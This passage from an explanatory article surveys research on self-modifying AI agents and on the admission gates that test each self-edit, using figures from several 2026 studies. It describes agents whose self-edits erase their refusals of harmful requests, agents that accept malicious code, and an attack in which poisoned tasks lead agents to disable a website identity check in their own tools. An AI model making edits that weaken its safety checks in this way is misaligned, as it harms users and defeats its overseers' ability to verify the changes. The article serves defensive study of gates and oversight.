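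In the tool tests, each of 25 cases had two parts. The agent first did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and could save the tool it wrote. It then got a similar task with a security risk, such as an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. On average across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely.

In a little over half of those failures, the saved tool was vulnerable. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, for instance by skipping a check. An admission gate that inspected only the new tool would miss these unsafe uses. The experiment had no comparison group of agents that wrote fresh code each time, so it doesn't show how much of the 65.5% comes from saving and reusing tools.

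Agents also adopted other people's tools too readily. Even the most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the popular open-source projects into which the researchers had inserted malicious code.

An automated search revised a coding agent's workflow for 20 rounds, keeping changes that helped on programming exercises. The workflow began as a single step that wrote an answer, and the best version made three independent attempts and selected one. The Darwin Gödel Machine's winning agent used a similar method. The refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the change looks harmless. The selecting step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request is often the most dangerous.

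The search took place offline, so a developer could have caught the problem by testing the winning scaffold for safety. If a deployed agent made the same change, the earlier safety result would no longer be true.

### Fixes that helped in part

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies, mostly extra instructions. For memory, they told the agent to treat past cases as references and decide independently. For workflow, they added an instruction to the selecting step to pay attention to safety.

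| Change to the agent | Measure | Before | After | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies from past tasks | Refusals of harmful code requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Record of past ratings | Harmful shortcuts | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Three attempts, one selected | Refusals of harmful code requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Each fix recovered only about a quarter of what the agent had lost. An instruction to check outside projects for safety did better, raising one model's refusals of malicious code from 7.3% to 69.0%, but the model still accepted nearly a third. Shao and colleagues proposed automatic scanning for tools that agents write themselves, and a second check when those tools are reused, but tested neither. These fixes are simple first attempts, so their weak results don't show that stronger ones would fail.

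### Safety losses that build up or persist

A bad edit would matter less if later edits tended to undo it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers for *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* and found little evidence on repair in later versions, or on how agents behave when they resume changing after a repair. Two experiments from 2026 give reasons to doubt that later edits correct the problem.

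Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents learn from harmless tasks only and then tested them on harmful ones. The models' weights stayed fixed. Across seven models and three benchmarks, the rate of unsafe behaviour rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, went from 37% to 50% on a set of harmful browser tasks.

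Longer prompts can make models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether length explained the result by removing the stored experience and padding the instructions to the same length. GPT-4o's rate on the browser tasks was then 38%, compared with 51% for an agent that kept updating its memory and could use its stored experience. The difference evidently came from the content of that experience, which mostly describes how to complete tasks and, as a record of completed ones, contains few examples of declining.

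Some of the increase reflects greater competence. In simulated household tasks, between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, arose mainly because experience had taught the agent the correct output format. The agent had tried to carry out the harmful instruction before but failed because its output was in the wrong format. A safety score can thus be good partly because an agent makes mistakes, and any edit that reduces those mistakes will lower the score.

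When agents added to their memory as they worked, their rate of unsafe behavior rose early and stayed high. No model returned to its starting level in tests run every 20 steps, and safety worsened further in runs of more than 800 steps. Storing examples of refusals alongside successes limited the rise but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, had three self-modifying coding agents improve themselves on tasks they could pass only by turning off a standard check on a website's identity. The agents wrote this habit into their own instructions or tools, and then left the check off in ordinary programs where leaving it on would have caused no trouble. Agents that improved themselves on normal versions of the tasks did not.

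The researchers then let one affected agent of each kind continue revising itself on better tests. The table shows how many of 30 programs still had the flaw afterwards.

| Agent | After normal tasks | After a general security benchmark | After tests aimed at the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents | 30 | 30 | 0 |

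Normal tasks didn't remove the flaw because a program with the check turned off still fetches the page and passes. The security benchmark included a task on this check, but its wording triggered the flaw only about half the time, so it put little pressure on the agents to change. Only tests written with knowledge of the flaw worked well, and a developer can't write those before learning of the flaw. Even with these tests, two of the three agents kept some version of the faulty code or instruction.

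The attack works only if someone supplies bad tasks, and several other flaws the researchers tried to introduce didn't take hold. It initially failed on the original Darwin Gödel Machine, apparently because that system's prompt asks for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks. Roesner and Kohno had to change the prompt before the attack worked. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats the experiment as a reason to recheck security requirements at each revision, and to reassess the tests themselves when an agent changes the procedure it uses to improve itself.

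### Why the size of an edit is a poor guide

A small code edit can have a large effect on safety. Rewording a review instruction lowered one model's score by 22 points, and a short standing instruction about website checks made nearly every relevant program insecure. Adding a second agent as critic took substantial engineering but changed the overall score by less than a point. The size of an edit seems to matter less than whether it changes the information that reaches the model, what the model treats as success, or which of several answers the agent uses. A reviewer can look for these changes, but counting changed lines won't reveal them.

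The experiments don't establish how common harmful edits are. The pre-registered study tested generic scaffolds that had not been selected for performance, whereas a self-modifying agent keeps edits that help it finish tasks, a goal that conflicts with refusing them. The study's near-zero averages may therefore understate the risk. Shao and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Roesner and Kohno looked for harm where they expected to find it, so their figures probably overstate the harm from a typical edit.

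Even a low rate of harmful edits would matter for the shop. Its agent adopts 520 edits a year, so if one in a hundred seriously damaged safety, it would adopt about five of those each year, and the findings on persistence suggest that some would stay. Deciding which edits need new tests is therefore a substantial, separate problem.

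## Testing each change before it takes effect

One response to harmful edits is to test every edit and adopt only those that pass. MOSS tests edits on tasks the agent had already failed, but an admission gate can also check whether the agent still handles the tasks it used to handle. In two autumn 2026 studies of gates that check both, many edits that fixed a visible problem would have caused another elsewhere.

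### The steps of an admission gate

Suppose the shop's support agent refunds $48,213 on a $40 order because it has used the order number, 48213, as the amount. It then proposes an edit to its refund tool that caps each refund at the price of the order. A full gate would handle the edit as follows:

1. The agent submits the edit with a record of the failure that prompted it.
2. The gate builds a candidate with the edit applied and runs it in isolation, with a dummy payment service.
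3. The candidate handles the failed request again.
4. The candidate handles a set of protected cases, which are requests that the current version gets right.
5. The gate accepts or rejects the edit by a rule that the shop fixed in advance.
6. The gate writes the edit, the test results and the decision to a log.
7. An accepted edit goes live provisionally, while the shop keeps the old version ready.

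*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates this testing from decisions about who may authorize a change and which users or projects receive it. A refund cap that passes every test might still need the finance team's approval, and the shop could try it in one country first. A gate can also have a separate model read the edit, but the steps above rely only on running the candidate.

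The gate has to run outside the code that the agent can edit, because otherwise one bad edit could disable both the agent and the check on later edits. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that does this. An agent in Exo can rewrite nearly all of its scaffold in the middle of a task, but a protected layer keeps a history that the agent can add to but not erase. A separate program, the guardian, decides whether a rewritten version may start.

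Exo has handled on the order of 10,000 tasks in production. By default, its guardian checks only that new code builds, so it would accept a version that had lost its refund limit. Krentsel and colleagues leave stricter guardians to future work.

### Replaying the failure

Rerunning a failed request is hard because the model may answer differently and the order database may have changed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records each model reply, tool result and routing decision so that a developer can replay the run later. If every step came from the record, the edited code would never run, and the test would give the same verdict whatever the edit did. The software therefore takes some steps from the record and runs others live. For the oversized refund, it would pass the model's recorded request for $48,213 to the new refund tool, which should refuse it.

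Chawla and Koul built six small incidents of this kind, including a refund based on an order number. In all six, the faulty code failed and the repaired code passed when the replay was partly live. Both versions failed when the replay was taken entirely from the record.

Even a good replay tests only one input. When the researchers made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as altering a comparison or a constant, the replays detected 51. Another 110 were undetectable with these recordings, because the recorded input either never reached the changed code or led to the same decision despite the change. In the shop's case, if a bug set the cap at $4,000 for every order, the tool would still block a payment of $48,213, so the replay would pass. The incidents also used simulated models. If an edit rewrites the agent's prompt, the recorded replies no longer apply and the real model has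 to answer again.

A gate should also confirm that the failure a change is meant to fix really happened. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models logs of a simple board game and asked them to choose guards that would remove the failures. Every move in the logs was legal, but in 15 of 60 runs a model chose a guard against a "special-rule violation", typically because some games included repeat visits to the same square. This never happened when the logs had no repeat visits. One model accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, so the rate for other models could be very different.

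The unnecessary guard had no effect on play, so it passed any gate that only checked whether results had become worse. After four rounds in which agents could add guards but not remove them, 11 of 60 agents had acquired it. When the logs also contained real failures and the gate required an improvement, two of 60 acquired it, because it arrived in the same batch as useful fixes. Requiring a confirmed failure that the guard would prevent kept it out every time while still letting the useful fixes in. A guard that does nothing is a minor problem, but a harmful edit could get in the same way, which is a good reason to test edits one at a time.

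### Telling a regression from chance

The shop could start with the 380 test tasks that its released agent passed as its protected cases. But an agent sometimes fails a task it usually passes. If the agent has a 1% chance of failing each of these tasks on any run, it will fail about four of them on average, even after an edit that has no effect on its performance. A gate that allowed no failures would reject such an edit 98% of the time.

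Repeating the tests helps, but it is expensive. Bhardwaj (2026) estimates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a 10-point drop in the pass rate for one scenario takes about 100 runs. Testing fifty scenarios would take 5,000 runs per edit and cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 a run. A shop making ten edits a week would need 50,000 runs. In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping each test once the evidence was clear enough cut the number of runs by 78%, but the same reduction here would still leave 11,000 runs a week.

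With fewer runs, the evidence is often too weak to support either a pass or a fail, so Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". The cautious policy is to keep the current version whenever a result is inconclusive, but this will reject many small improvements.

The gate also needs a rule for counting gains and losses. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends requiring statistical evidence of a net gain and checking separately for tasks the agent can no longer do, since a net gain can hide them. Results on single tasks are noisy, however, and a group of related cases gives a steadier result. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing which regression tests to run, works with such groups. The shop might group all refunds on gift cards, for example. A loss confined to gift cards would then show up in that group's result even if the overall score barely moved.

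### A gate for credit screening

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) used a simulation of credit screening to test a gate that checks for both gains and losses. The simulation contained no language models. The agent applied a fixed rule but gave the opposite answer 2% of the time, to imitate mistakes in execution. A program proposed edits chosen at random from a defined set.

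Each case was an alert about someone with a stake in a company, prompted by something like an official designation or bad press. The agent had to flag the case if the alert was of a listed type and the stake was at least 25%, and clear it otherwise. Partway through each run, the regulator's reading of the rule changed in one of three ways:

- The ownership threshold rose.
- Some types of alert stopped counting.
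- The threshold began to apply to the effective stake through a chain of companies. Someone who owns half of a firm that owns 40% of another has an effective stake of 20% in the second.

Each change meant that the old agent flagged too many cases. Three levels of severity and 10 random seeds for each made 90 runs.

The gate compares the current version and the candidate on the same past cases. Take an edit meant to reduce false flags. Let $n$ be the number of past cases that the agent should clear, $b$ the number of these that only the candidate gets right, and $c$ the number that only the current version gets right. The estimated improvement and its variance are

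$$\hat g=\frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{var}}=\frac{b+c}{n^2}-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n^3}.$$

The gate admits the edit if it meets two conditions. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the improvement must be above zero:

$$\hat g-1.96\sqrt{\widehat{\mathrm{var}}}>0.$$

The second condition is that the candidate may get wrong at most 0.5% of the past cases that the current version gets right, counting both missed and false flags.

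On the shop's 400 test tasks, the rule would let an edit break one of the 380 passing tasks but not two. The edit would have to fix at least four of the 20 failing tasks if it broke none, and at least seven if it broke one. The edit from the earlier example, which fixed five tasks and broke five, would fail both conditions. The rule would also reject some good edits. The refund cap, for example, fixes one expensive failure that is too rare for the gain to be statistically significant. The rule suits cases where a change in the world causes many similar errors at once, as in the simulation.

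Across the 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits. For comparison, Akhtyamov ran the same search with a simpler check that admitted any edit that made fewer visible errors in the latest 500 cases. This ungated version admitted 550 edits, 309 of which increased errors on past cases. The rate of missed flags ended above 10% in 49 of the 90 runs. The table gives the average rates of false flags and missed flags at medium severity.

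| Change in the rule | No edits (false / missed) | With the gate (false / missed) | Without the gate (false / missed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ownership threshold | 28.0% / 1.9% | 1.9% / 1.9% | 1.9% / 1.9% |
| Fewer types of alert | 36.9% / 1.8% | 2.0% / 1.8% | 2.0% / 79.7% |
| Effective stake | 27.4% / 1.9% | 2.0% / 1.9% | 2.0% / 32.7% |

None of the 144 admitted edits increased errors on a second set of past cases that the gate hadn't used. Akhtyamov points out that this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Both sets came from alternate cases in the same stream, with labels from the same rule, so an edit that passes on one set will nearly always pass on the other. The comparison with the ungated search is more informative.

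### Why the ungated search loosened the screen

In the simulation, analysts reviewed every flagged case, so they found every false flag. They audited only 5% of cleared cases, so they found about one missed flag in 20. If an edit made the agent clear 20 cases it had wrongly flagged and 100 it had rightly flagged, the analysts would see 20 fewer false flags and about five new missed flags. The edit would look like an improvement even though it added 80 errors overall.

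For example, the gate rejected an edit that instructed the agent to stop treating official designations as a reason to flag. On past cases, the edit removed 287 false flags and added four, so it met the first condition. But it also made the agent wrong on 864 of the 6,696 cases it had been getting right (12.9%), mostly by clearing designated owners whom it should have flagged.

The size of the effect depends on the assumed 5% audit rate and on the direction of the regulator's change. When the regulator raised the ownership threshold, clearing more cases was the correct response, and the ungated search did little harm.

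The shop's feedback is probably lopsided in the same way. Customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but rarely when it wrongly grants one. An agent that edits itself to reduce complaints would tend to grant more refunds. The protected cases therefore need to include many requests that the agent should refuse, with correct answers that don't come from complaints.

### Outdated labels and correct repairs that failed

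In another variant, the gate still used the labels from before the regulator's change. It rejected all 8,490 proposed edits, including 470 that were exactly the correct repair. A correct repair creates errors when measured against the old labels, so it can't pass.

Someone therefore has to update the answers before the gate can work. In the main version, a program applied the new rule to the stored facts of each past case. In practice, a compliance team would have to write that rule as code. The agent can then search for edits on its own, but people decide what counts as correct. If they write the rule wrongly, the gate will admit edits that follow the mistake. The shop would face the same task whenever it changed its refund policy.

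The gate also blocked correct repairs when labels were up to date. At the highest severity of the effective-stake change, it accepted the right repair in only five of 10 runs and rejected it 24 times in all. The cause was the simulated 2% error rate. The old check was wrong on roughly a fifth of cases. In 2% of those, the same random error made the old version's answer right and the repaired agent's answer wrong. These losses come to about 0.5% of the cases that the old version got right, almost exactly the limit.

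Raising the limit to 1% let the correct repair through in all 10 runs and admitted no harmful edits, but Akhtyamov tried this only for the effective-stake change. No harmful edits got through at the lower limit either, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection the shop would lose by raising it. A better rule, which Akhtyamov proposes for the next version, would adjust the limit to the number of accidental losses expected from each edit. Because the limit applies to each edit separately, any limit above zero still lets small losses accumulate over many edits.

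### A gate for agents that write their own rules

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a gate with real language models in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. When a task goes badly, their agent writes itself a rule in plain language, such as an instruction to verify a file path before deleting anything. The agent can't edit the gate, the scoring or the stored test cases. They ran the trial with four models on four sets of tasks: everyday apps, the command line, airline customer service and retail customer service.

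Where possible, the gate replays up to three failed sessions and up to two protected ones with the new rule in place. It scores each replay from 0 to 1 on measures such as task completion and correct tool use. To pass, a rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 in at least one failed session, and no score may fall by 0.05 or more in any session. Because improving one failed session is enough, this gate could admit a fix like the refund cap.

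The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate promoted 1,244 to permanent use. Replays led to about 420 of the promotions and 383 of the rejections. Of the 383 rules rejected after replays, 172 hadn't fixed the failure that prompted them, and the other 211 (55%) had improved on that failure but made a protected case worse. A gate that replayed only failures would have promoted those 211 too, so about a third of the rules it promoted after replays would have had a known regression.

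The figure of 211 could be too high or too low. Two protected cases are a tiny sample, so the gate probably missed many regressions. But the models' behaviour varies from run to run, so some of the 211 may be due to chance. Tayebati and colleagues didn't measure whether repeated replays would give the same verdict.

### Where the validation was weak

Replays settled only about 800 of the 2,306 proposals. According to Tayebati and colleagues, the rest went through a fallback called a forward trial, in which the new rule takes effect provisionally and the gate counts failures over the next three sessions. The rule passes if the failure stops or becomes at least five percentage points less frequent. When the gate has no earlier sessions to compare with, it uses a prior failure rate of 100%, so a rule can pass even if the failure recurs in two of the three sessions.

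Forward trials include no protected cases, so they can't detect harm to other tasks. They also apply an unproven rule to live tasks. The gate switches to a forward trial after three inconclusive replays, so the rules with the least clear evidence get the easier test.

On the command-line tasks, the gate couldn't use replays because each one would have required rebuilding the task's environment. It promoted all 70 rules the agents proposed there. On the airline tasks, the researchers set the maximum replay length in agent turns, but the benchmark counted messages, so many replays stopped before they reached the behaviour that the rule was supposed to change.

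Agents with the full system completed more tasks than agents without it in all 16 pairings of model and task set, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. In one of those two, GPT-5.6-Terra averaged 0.723 with the system and 0.701 without it on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. The trial had no group of agents that adopted their rules without testing them first, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the testing.

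Exo's results suggest that the gate may not have been essential. Its guardian checked only that the edited code built, yet its self-editing agents passed 96.9% of held-out AppWorld tasks, the same as agents that couldn't edit their scaffold, and cost 61% less to run. However, the self-editing agents received correct grades after each task while learning, which the shop's agent would rarely get. Still, a capable model with good feedback may often make edits that do no measurable harm to its performance on ordinary tasks.

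The testing also raised total spending to 1.72 times that of the agents without the system. Tasks took between 1.7 and 7 times as long, mostly because the agent waited for its scores after each turn. The shop could avoid most of the delay by testing edits overnight, though its agent would then repeat the day's mistakes until the next morning.

### Records and provisional release

A candidate can pass its tests and still do worse in live use. Cai and colleagues say MOSS has rollback for this reason, since its trial containers lack users' stored data and live traffic. Zhou and colleagues recommend treating every accepted edit as provisional, so that an operator can later revise, quarantine or retire it. This requires knowing which version handled each request. Otherwise, when the shop discovers a wrong refund a month later, it can't tell which of some 40 edits may have caused it.

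Akhtyamov's gate writes a log entry for every decision, including rejections, before an edit goes live. Each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone checking the log can detect a missing or reordered entry. Tayebati and colleagues also record the test case and the improvement that justified each promoted rule.

Restoring the old code may not fully undo an edit. If the edited agent has rebuilt a search index or saved new memories, the old version will inherit them. Exo can roll back the agent's code, stored data and working environment separately, so an operator can remove a bad edit without losing a customer's conversation. Rollback cannot reverse actions outside the computer. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that has crushed an object, and the shop would have the same problem with money it had already sent.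 Limiting total refunds during the provisional period would at least cap the loss.

### What the tests leave out

A gate can catch only the regressions its tests measure. Tayebati and colleagues tested whether agents completed tasks and used tools correctly, but not whether they still refused harmful requests. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, a workflow change made a coding agent better at programming but removed most of its refusals. A gate that tested only task completion and tool use would probably have admitted that change. Including harmful requests among the protected cases would very likely have exposed such a large drop in refusals.

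The scoring can also be wrong. During development, Tayebati and colleagues found that the models scoring the runs sometimes penalized agents for using the system's own diagnostic tools. This mistake appeared in 14% of the written explanations they sampled. After they noticed the problem, they reduced it to 0.17% by giving the models clearer instructions.

Protected cases work for harms that the shop has thought of. A gate built from normal tasks would have admitted the disabled website check in Roesner and Kohno's experiment, with every protected case still passing. After discovering such a fault, the shop can block later edits that repeat it, but the first edit will already have gone live.

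## Keeping errors bounded over a long series of changes

An admission gate evaluates one edit at a time. Even if it is rarely wrong about a single edit, it can still make a mistake over a year in which the shop's agent makes ten edits a week. Suppose a gate has a 5% chance of accepting any given bad edit, and the agent proposes 100 bad edits with independent test results. The chance that the gate accepts at least one of them is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%.

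An agent can also get worse without the gate making any mistakes. Akhtyamov's gate allows each edit to break up to 0.5% of the cases that the current version gets right. If 50 edits in a row each break that many, and no edit fixes the broken cases, the agent will still get right only $0.995^{50}$, or 78%, of the cases it originally got right. At ten edits a week, this takes five weeks.

Both sums are pessimistic, since edits also repair things and few will use their full allowance. But a gate that compares each candidate only with the previous version does not track the total loss. Wei and colleagues show that the guaranteed limit on what an agent forgets is the sum of the allowances for all its edits, so a developer has to set those allowances with the whole series in mind. One precaution that takes little extra effort is to also compare each candidate with the originally released version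 and cap the total loss.

### Six reminders in a row

*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a decline of this kind. The HarnessX system uses a language model to read an agent's transcripts and edit the agent's scaffold over many rounds. In theory, its gate is strict, because it rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent had solved before.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled simulated customer service for a telecom company and was scored on how often it complied with the company's rules. HarnessX added a "reminder" to the agent's instructions in each of five consecutive rounds, and all five edits passed the gate. Compliance rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. The sixth reminder also passed, and compliance fell 14 points to 80.7%.

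The gate missed the problem largely because it counted a task as solved if either of the agent's two attempts succeeded. An agent that succeeds on 95% of its attempts at a task will pass such a check 99.8% of the time. If its success rate falls to 70%, it will still pass 91% of the time. Several edits can therefore each make the agent less reliable at a task without the gate detecting it, until one more edit makes the damage visible.

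Before the sixth edit, the model that reviews proposed edits warned that all five earlier ones were of the same type, but it approved the sixth because its past predictions had mostly come true and the gate had recorded no regressions. By then the overall score had fallen more than five points from its peak, so an alarm on the running total would have caught the decline earlier. HarnessX recovered two rounds later, after it replaced the stack of reminders with a structural change.

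In a longer run, with GPT-5.4 answering 103 research questions, the agent's score fell from 73.8% to 49.5% over 15 rounds and did not recover, even though the same gate was in place throughout. When HarnessX instead kept several versions of the scaffold and sent each question to the version with the best record on similar questions, the final score was 87.4%. That score is probably too high, because the same questions were used to develop the scaffolds. Sampling error on 103 questions is about 8.5 points either way, so it is unlikely to explain the 24-point fall.

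### Sharing one error allowance over the whole series

Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, from 2003, requires a proof that each change is more useful than carrying on as before, so it would avoid accumulated error. Such a proof needs a formal model, which nobody has for a language model talking to customers.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test. Their gate compares the candidate with the current version on freshly drawn cases and adopts it only if there is strong evidence of a gain. The developer chooses a total allowance $\alpha$, which is the acceptable probability of ever adopting an edit that doesn't help. Each test then gets a share of it. One valid formula gives the $k$-th test an error probability of

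$$\alpha_k=\frac{\alpha}{k(k+1)}.$$

Because $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}=\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}$, the shares never add up to more than $\alpha$, however long the series runs. With $\alpha=0.05$, the first test may err with probability 2.5%, the second with 0.83%, and the tenth with $0.05/110$, or 0.045%.

The probability of at least one bad adoption can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so it stays at or below 5%, even when each edit depends on the results of earlier tests. However, the gate must freeze the candidate before it draws the test cases and count every test, including failed and interrupted ones. Restarting the software must not reset the count.

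The gate also has to require an improvement, because a rule that accepts anything "not much worse" can let quality decline over many approvals. In earlier work on medical software, researchers called this problem bio-creep.

As the allowance shrinks, an edit needs stronger evidence to pass. Wu and colleagues use a simple test that counts wins (tasks that only the candidate gets right) and losses (tasks that only the current version gets right), and ignores the rest. If an edit makes no difference overall, each of these tasks is like a coin flip, so the chance of $w$ wins and no losses is $2^{-w}$. An edit to the shop's agent that caused no losses would need 6 wins to pass the first test, 12 to pass the tenth and 23 to pass the 520th.

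But the agent fails only about 20 of every 400 tasks. If the shop used 400 fresh tasks each time, from the 229th test onwards it would reject even an edit that fixed all 20 failures and broke nothing, so the test sets have to grow over time. Wu and colleagues similarly prove that, in a simple model where every observation is a win or a loss, a gate whose tests have a fixed maximum size eventually stops accepting any edits.

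### How the shared allowance performed

None of the experiments by Wu and colleagues used a language-model agent. In one, a program adjusted the settings of a numerical integration method and scored them on 36 mathematical functions. In another, the researchers simulated edits that helped, did nothing or did harm. They ran each simulation setup 2,000 times, with 40 rounds per run.

The table compares three rules. "Quick screen" adopts any change that looks better on a few cases. "Separate tests" adds a confirmation test with a 5% error limit each time, and "shared allowance" divides a single 5% limit across the whole run. Final scores are comparable only within the same experiment.

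| Experiment | Rule | Runs with a useless or harmful adoption | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration settings | Quick screen | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Integration settings | Separate tests | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Integration settings | Shared allowance | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Simulated edits, large gains | Separate tests | 3.95% | 1.30 | 5,960 |
| Simulated edits, large gains | Shared allowance | 0.15% | 1.25 | 7,135 |
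| Simulated edits, small gains | Separate tests | 3.95% | 0.121 | 6,524 |
| Simulated edits, small gains | Shared allowance | 0.15% | 0.031 | 6,737 |

Confirmation tests clearly helped with the integration settings, where the quick screen often adopted harmful changes. With a stricter accuracy requirement, the quick screen made no errors and confirmation only added testing. The case for sharing the allowance is weaker. Sharing it reduced bad adoptions in the simulation, but nearly all those it prevented were edits with no effect. It also rejected many useful edits, and when gains were small, the final score was only a quarter as high. By the tenth test, a small but real gain had a 4.6% chance of passing, compared with 28.7% under a fixed 5% limit. No test limited to 512 comparisons could have raised the 4.6% chance above 14.6%.

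Separate tests also did much better than the 99.4% calculation suggests. That calculation assumes every bad edit has a full 5% chance of passing. In these experiments, the screen removed many bad edits first, and the confirmation test was stricter in practice than its nominal limit. I would still want the shared allowance for a product that changes for years, but mainly for its guarantee, since these experiments show little practical benefit.

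A final experiment applied the procedure to an image classifier whose weights changed through training. The first candidate gained 11.9 points on 25,000 test draws, and the gate adopted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development but had 401 wins and 405 losses in the confirmation test, so the gate kept the current version. The experiment shows that the procedure can run from start to finish, but two decisions are too few to estimate how often it errs over a long series.

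### The Two-Gate rule

The Statistical Gödel Machine looks only at the net gain. Cai and colleagues propose a rule for agent scaffolds that measures repairs and side effects separately. Because results vary from run to run, each task counts partly as failed and partly as working, in proportion to how often the current version fails or succeeds on it. The Two-Gate rule accepts an edit if three conditions hold:

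$$\hat L_k\ge\tau,\qquad \hat D_R\le\delta,$$

$$\Delta_k=\tau-\varepsilon_L-(1-\hat Z_k+\varepsilon_Z)(\delta+\varepsilon_D)>0.$$

A hat marks an estimate from test data. The table defines each symbol and works through an edit that repairs 60% of the shop agent's failures. All scores run from 0 to 1, so 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Symbol | Meaning | Original test | Errors doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
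| $\hat Z_k$ | Current version's failure rate | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| $\hat L_k$ | Rise in the overall score from repairing failures | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| $\hat D_R$ | Average size of the change on working tasks, up or down | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| $\tau$ | Smallest acceptable $\hat L_k$ | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| $\delta$ | Largest acceptable $\hat D_R$ | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| $\varepsilon_L$ | Possible error in $\hat L_k$ | 0.004 | 0.008 |
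| $\varepsilon_D$ | Possible error in $\hat D_R$ | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| $\varepsilon_Z$ | Possible error in $\hat Z_k$ | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| $\Delta_k$ | Guaranteed gain | 0.0067 | −0.0020 |

With the original errors, the guaranteed gain is $0.025-0.004-0.951\times0.015=0.0067$, and the edit passes. With the errors doubled, it is $0.025-0.008-0.952\times0.020=-0.0020$, so the rule rejects the edit even though its measured results are the same. The errors shrink with the square root of the amount of testing, so they double if the shop runs a quarter as many tests.

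The third condition is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the edit achieves only the minimum repair $\tau$ and that working tasks change by the full permitted amount, all for the worse. An edit that improves working tasks also counts toward the limit $\delta$, because $\hat D_R$ ignores the direction of change.

### How far the gains add up

If the error probabilities for all the steps add up to at most 5%, then with probability at least 95% the final agent beats the original by at least the sum of the guaranteed gains $\Delta_k$ of the accepted edits. Like the Statistical Gödel Machine's guarantee, this one doesn't require the steps to be independent. An agent that accepted three edits like the one in the table would have gained at least two points.

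The sum also limits how many edits can pass. The shop's agent starts at 95%, so it can gain at most five points. If each edit has a guaranteed gain of 0.67 points, the shop can accept no more than seven. To accept 520 edits a year, it would need an average guaranteed gain of less than a hundredth of a point, which it can't realistically measure. Unless new kinds of failure keep appearing, it is nearly impossible to keep making small edits and prove that each one helps.

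The rule stops accepting edits before the agent reaches a perfect score. Writing $J$ for the current version's average score and $\varepsilon_\Sigma$ for the combined measurement error, Cai and colleagues show that no edit can pass unless

$$J<1-(1-Z_k)\delta-\varepsilon_\Sigma.$$

With the original errors in the table, this ceiling is about 98.5%. Above it, even a harmless edit that fixed every remaining failure would not pass the rule, because those failures are too few to outweigh the assumed side effects.

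Cai and colleagues also give a version of the rule that subtracts the losses measured for each candidate, with a margin for error, instead of the full permitted change. This version can accept improvements above the ceiling. But the gains get smaller as the agent approaches a perfect score, and the number of test runs any reliable rule needs grows, in the worst case, at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap.

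An agent at 95% already requires a very large amount of measurement. The errors in the table are far smaller than the shop could achieve with the paper's formulas. Under those formulas, each version would have to attempt each test task about 3,000 times before the rule could accept any edit. Sharper statistics could reduce this number, but some repetition is unavoidable because the rule measures change task by task.

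In a small trial on data-science problems, Cai and colleagues generated 288 edits and applied a related rule with a realistic amount of testing, using 48 validation tasks for each of four groups of problems. The rule accepted two edits. Extra runs on separate tasks suggested that about a third of the edits met the target, though with wide margins of error. For one rejected edit, repeated runs supported a gain of at least 5.6 points on those tasks. The rule seems to have accepted so few edits mainly because there was too little evidence, rather than because good edits were scarce.

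### Why each accepted edit needs fresh test data

These guarantees assume that the test data played no part in producing the candidate. After an edit passes, the same data no longer qualifies, because the stored results show which tasks the old version failed, and the new version will fail a somewhat different set. The data also helped select the new version, so its score on that data is likely to be too high, as with the winner of an offline search.

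Each verdict reveals something about the tasks, and after many rounds the surviving edits will suit those particular tasks. Wei and colleagues point out that neither keeping the tasks secret nor correcting for the number of comparisons removes this dependence. The shop would need new tasks or statistical methods designed for reused data.

How many new tasks this takes depends heavily on the test. Wei and colleagues use an all-purpose bound. For $T$ tests of one candidate each, with $m$ fresh tasks per test, the margin of error is

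$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(T/\alpha)}{m}}.$$

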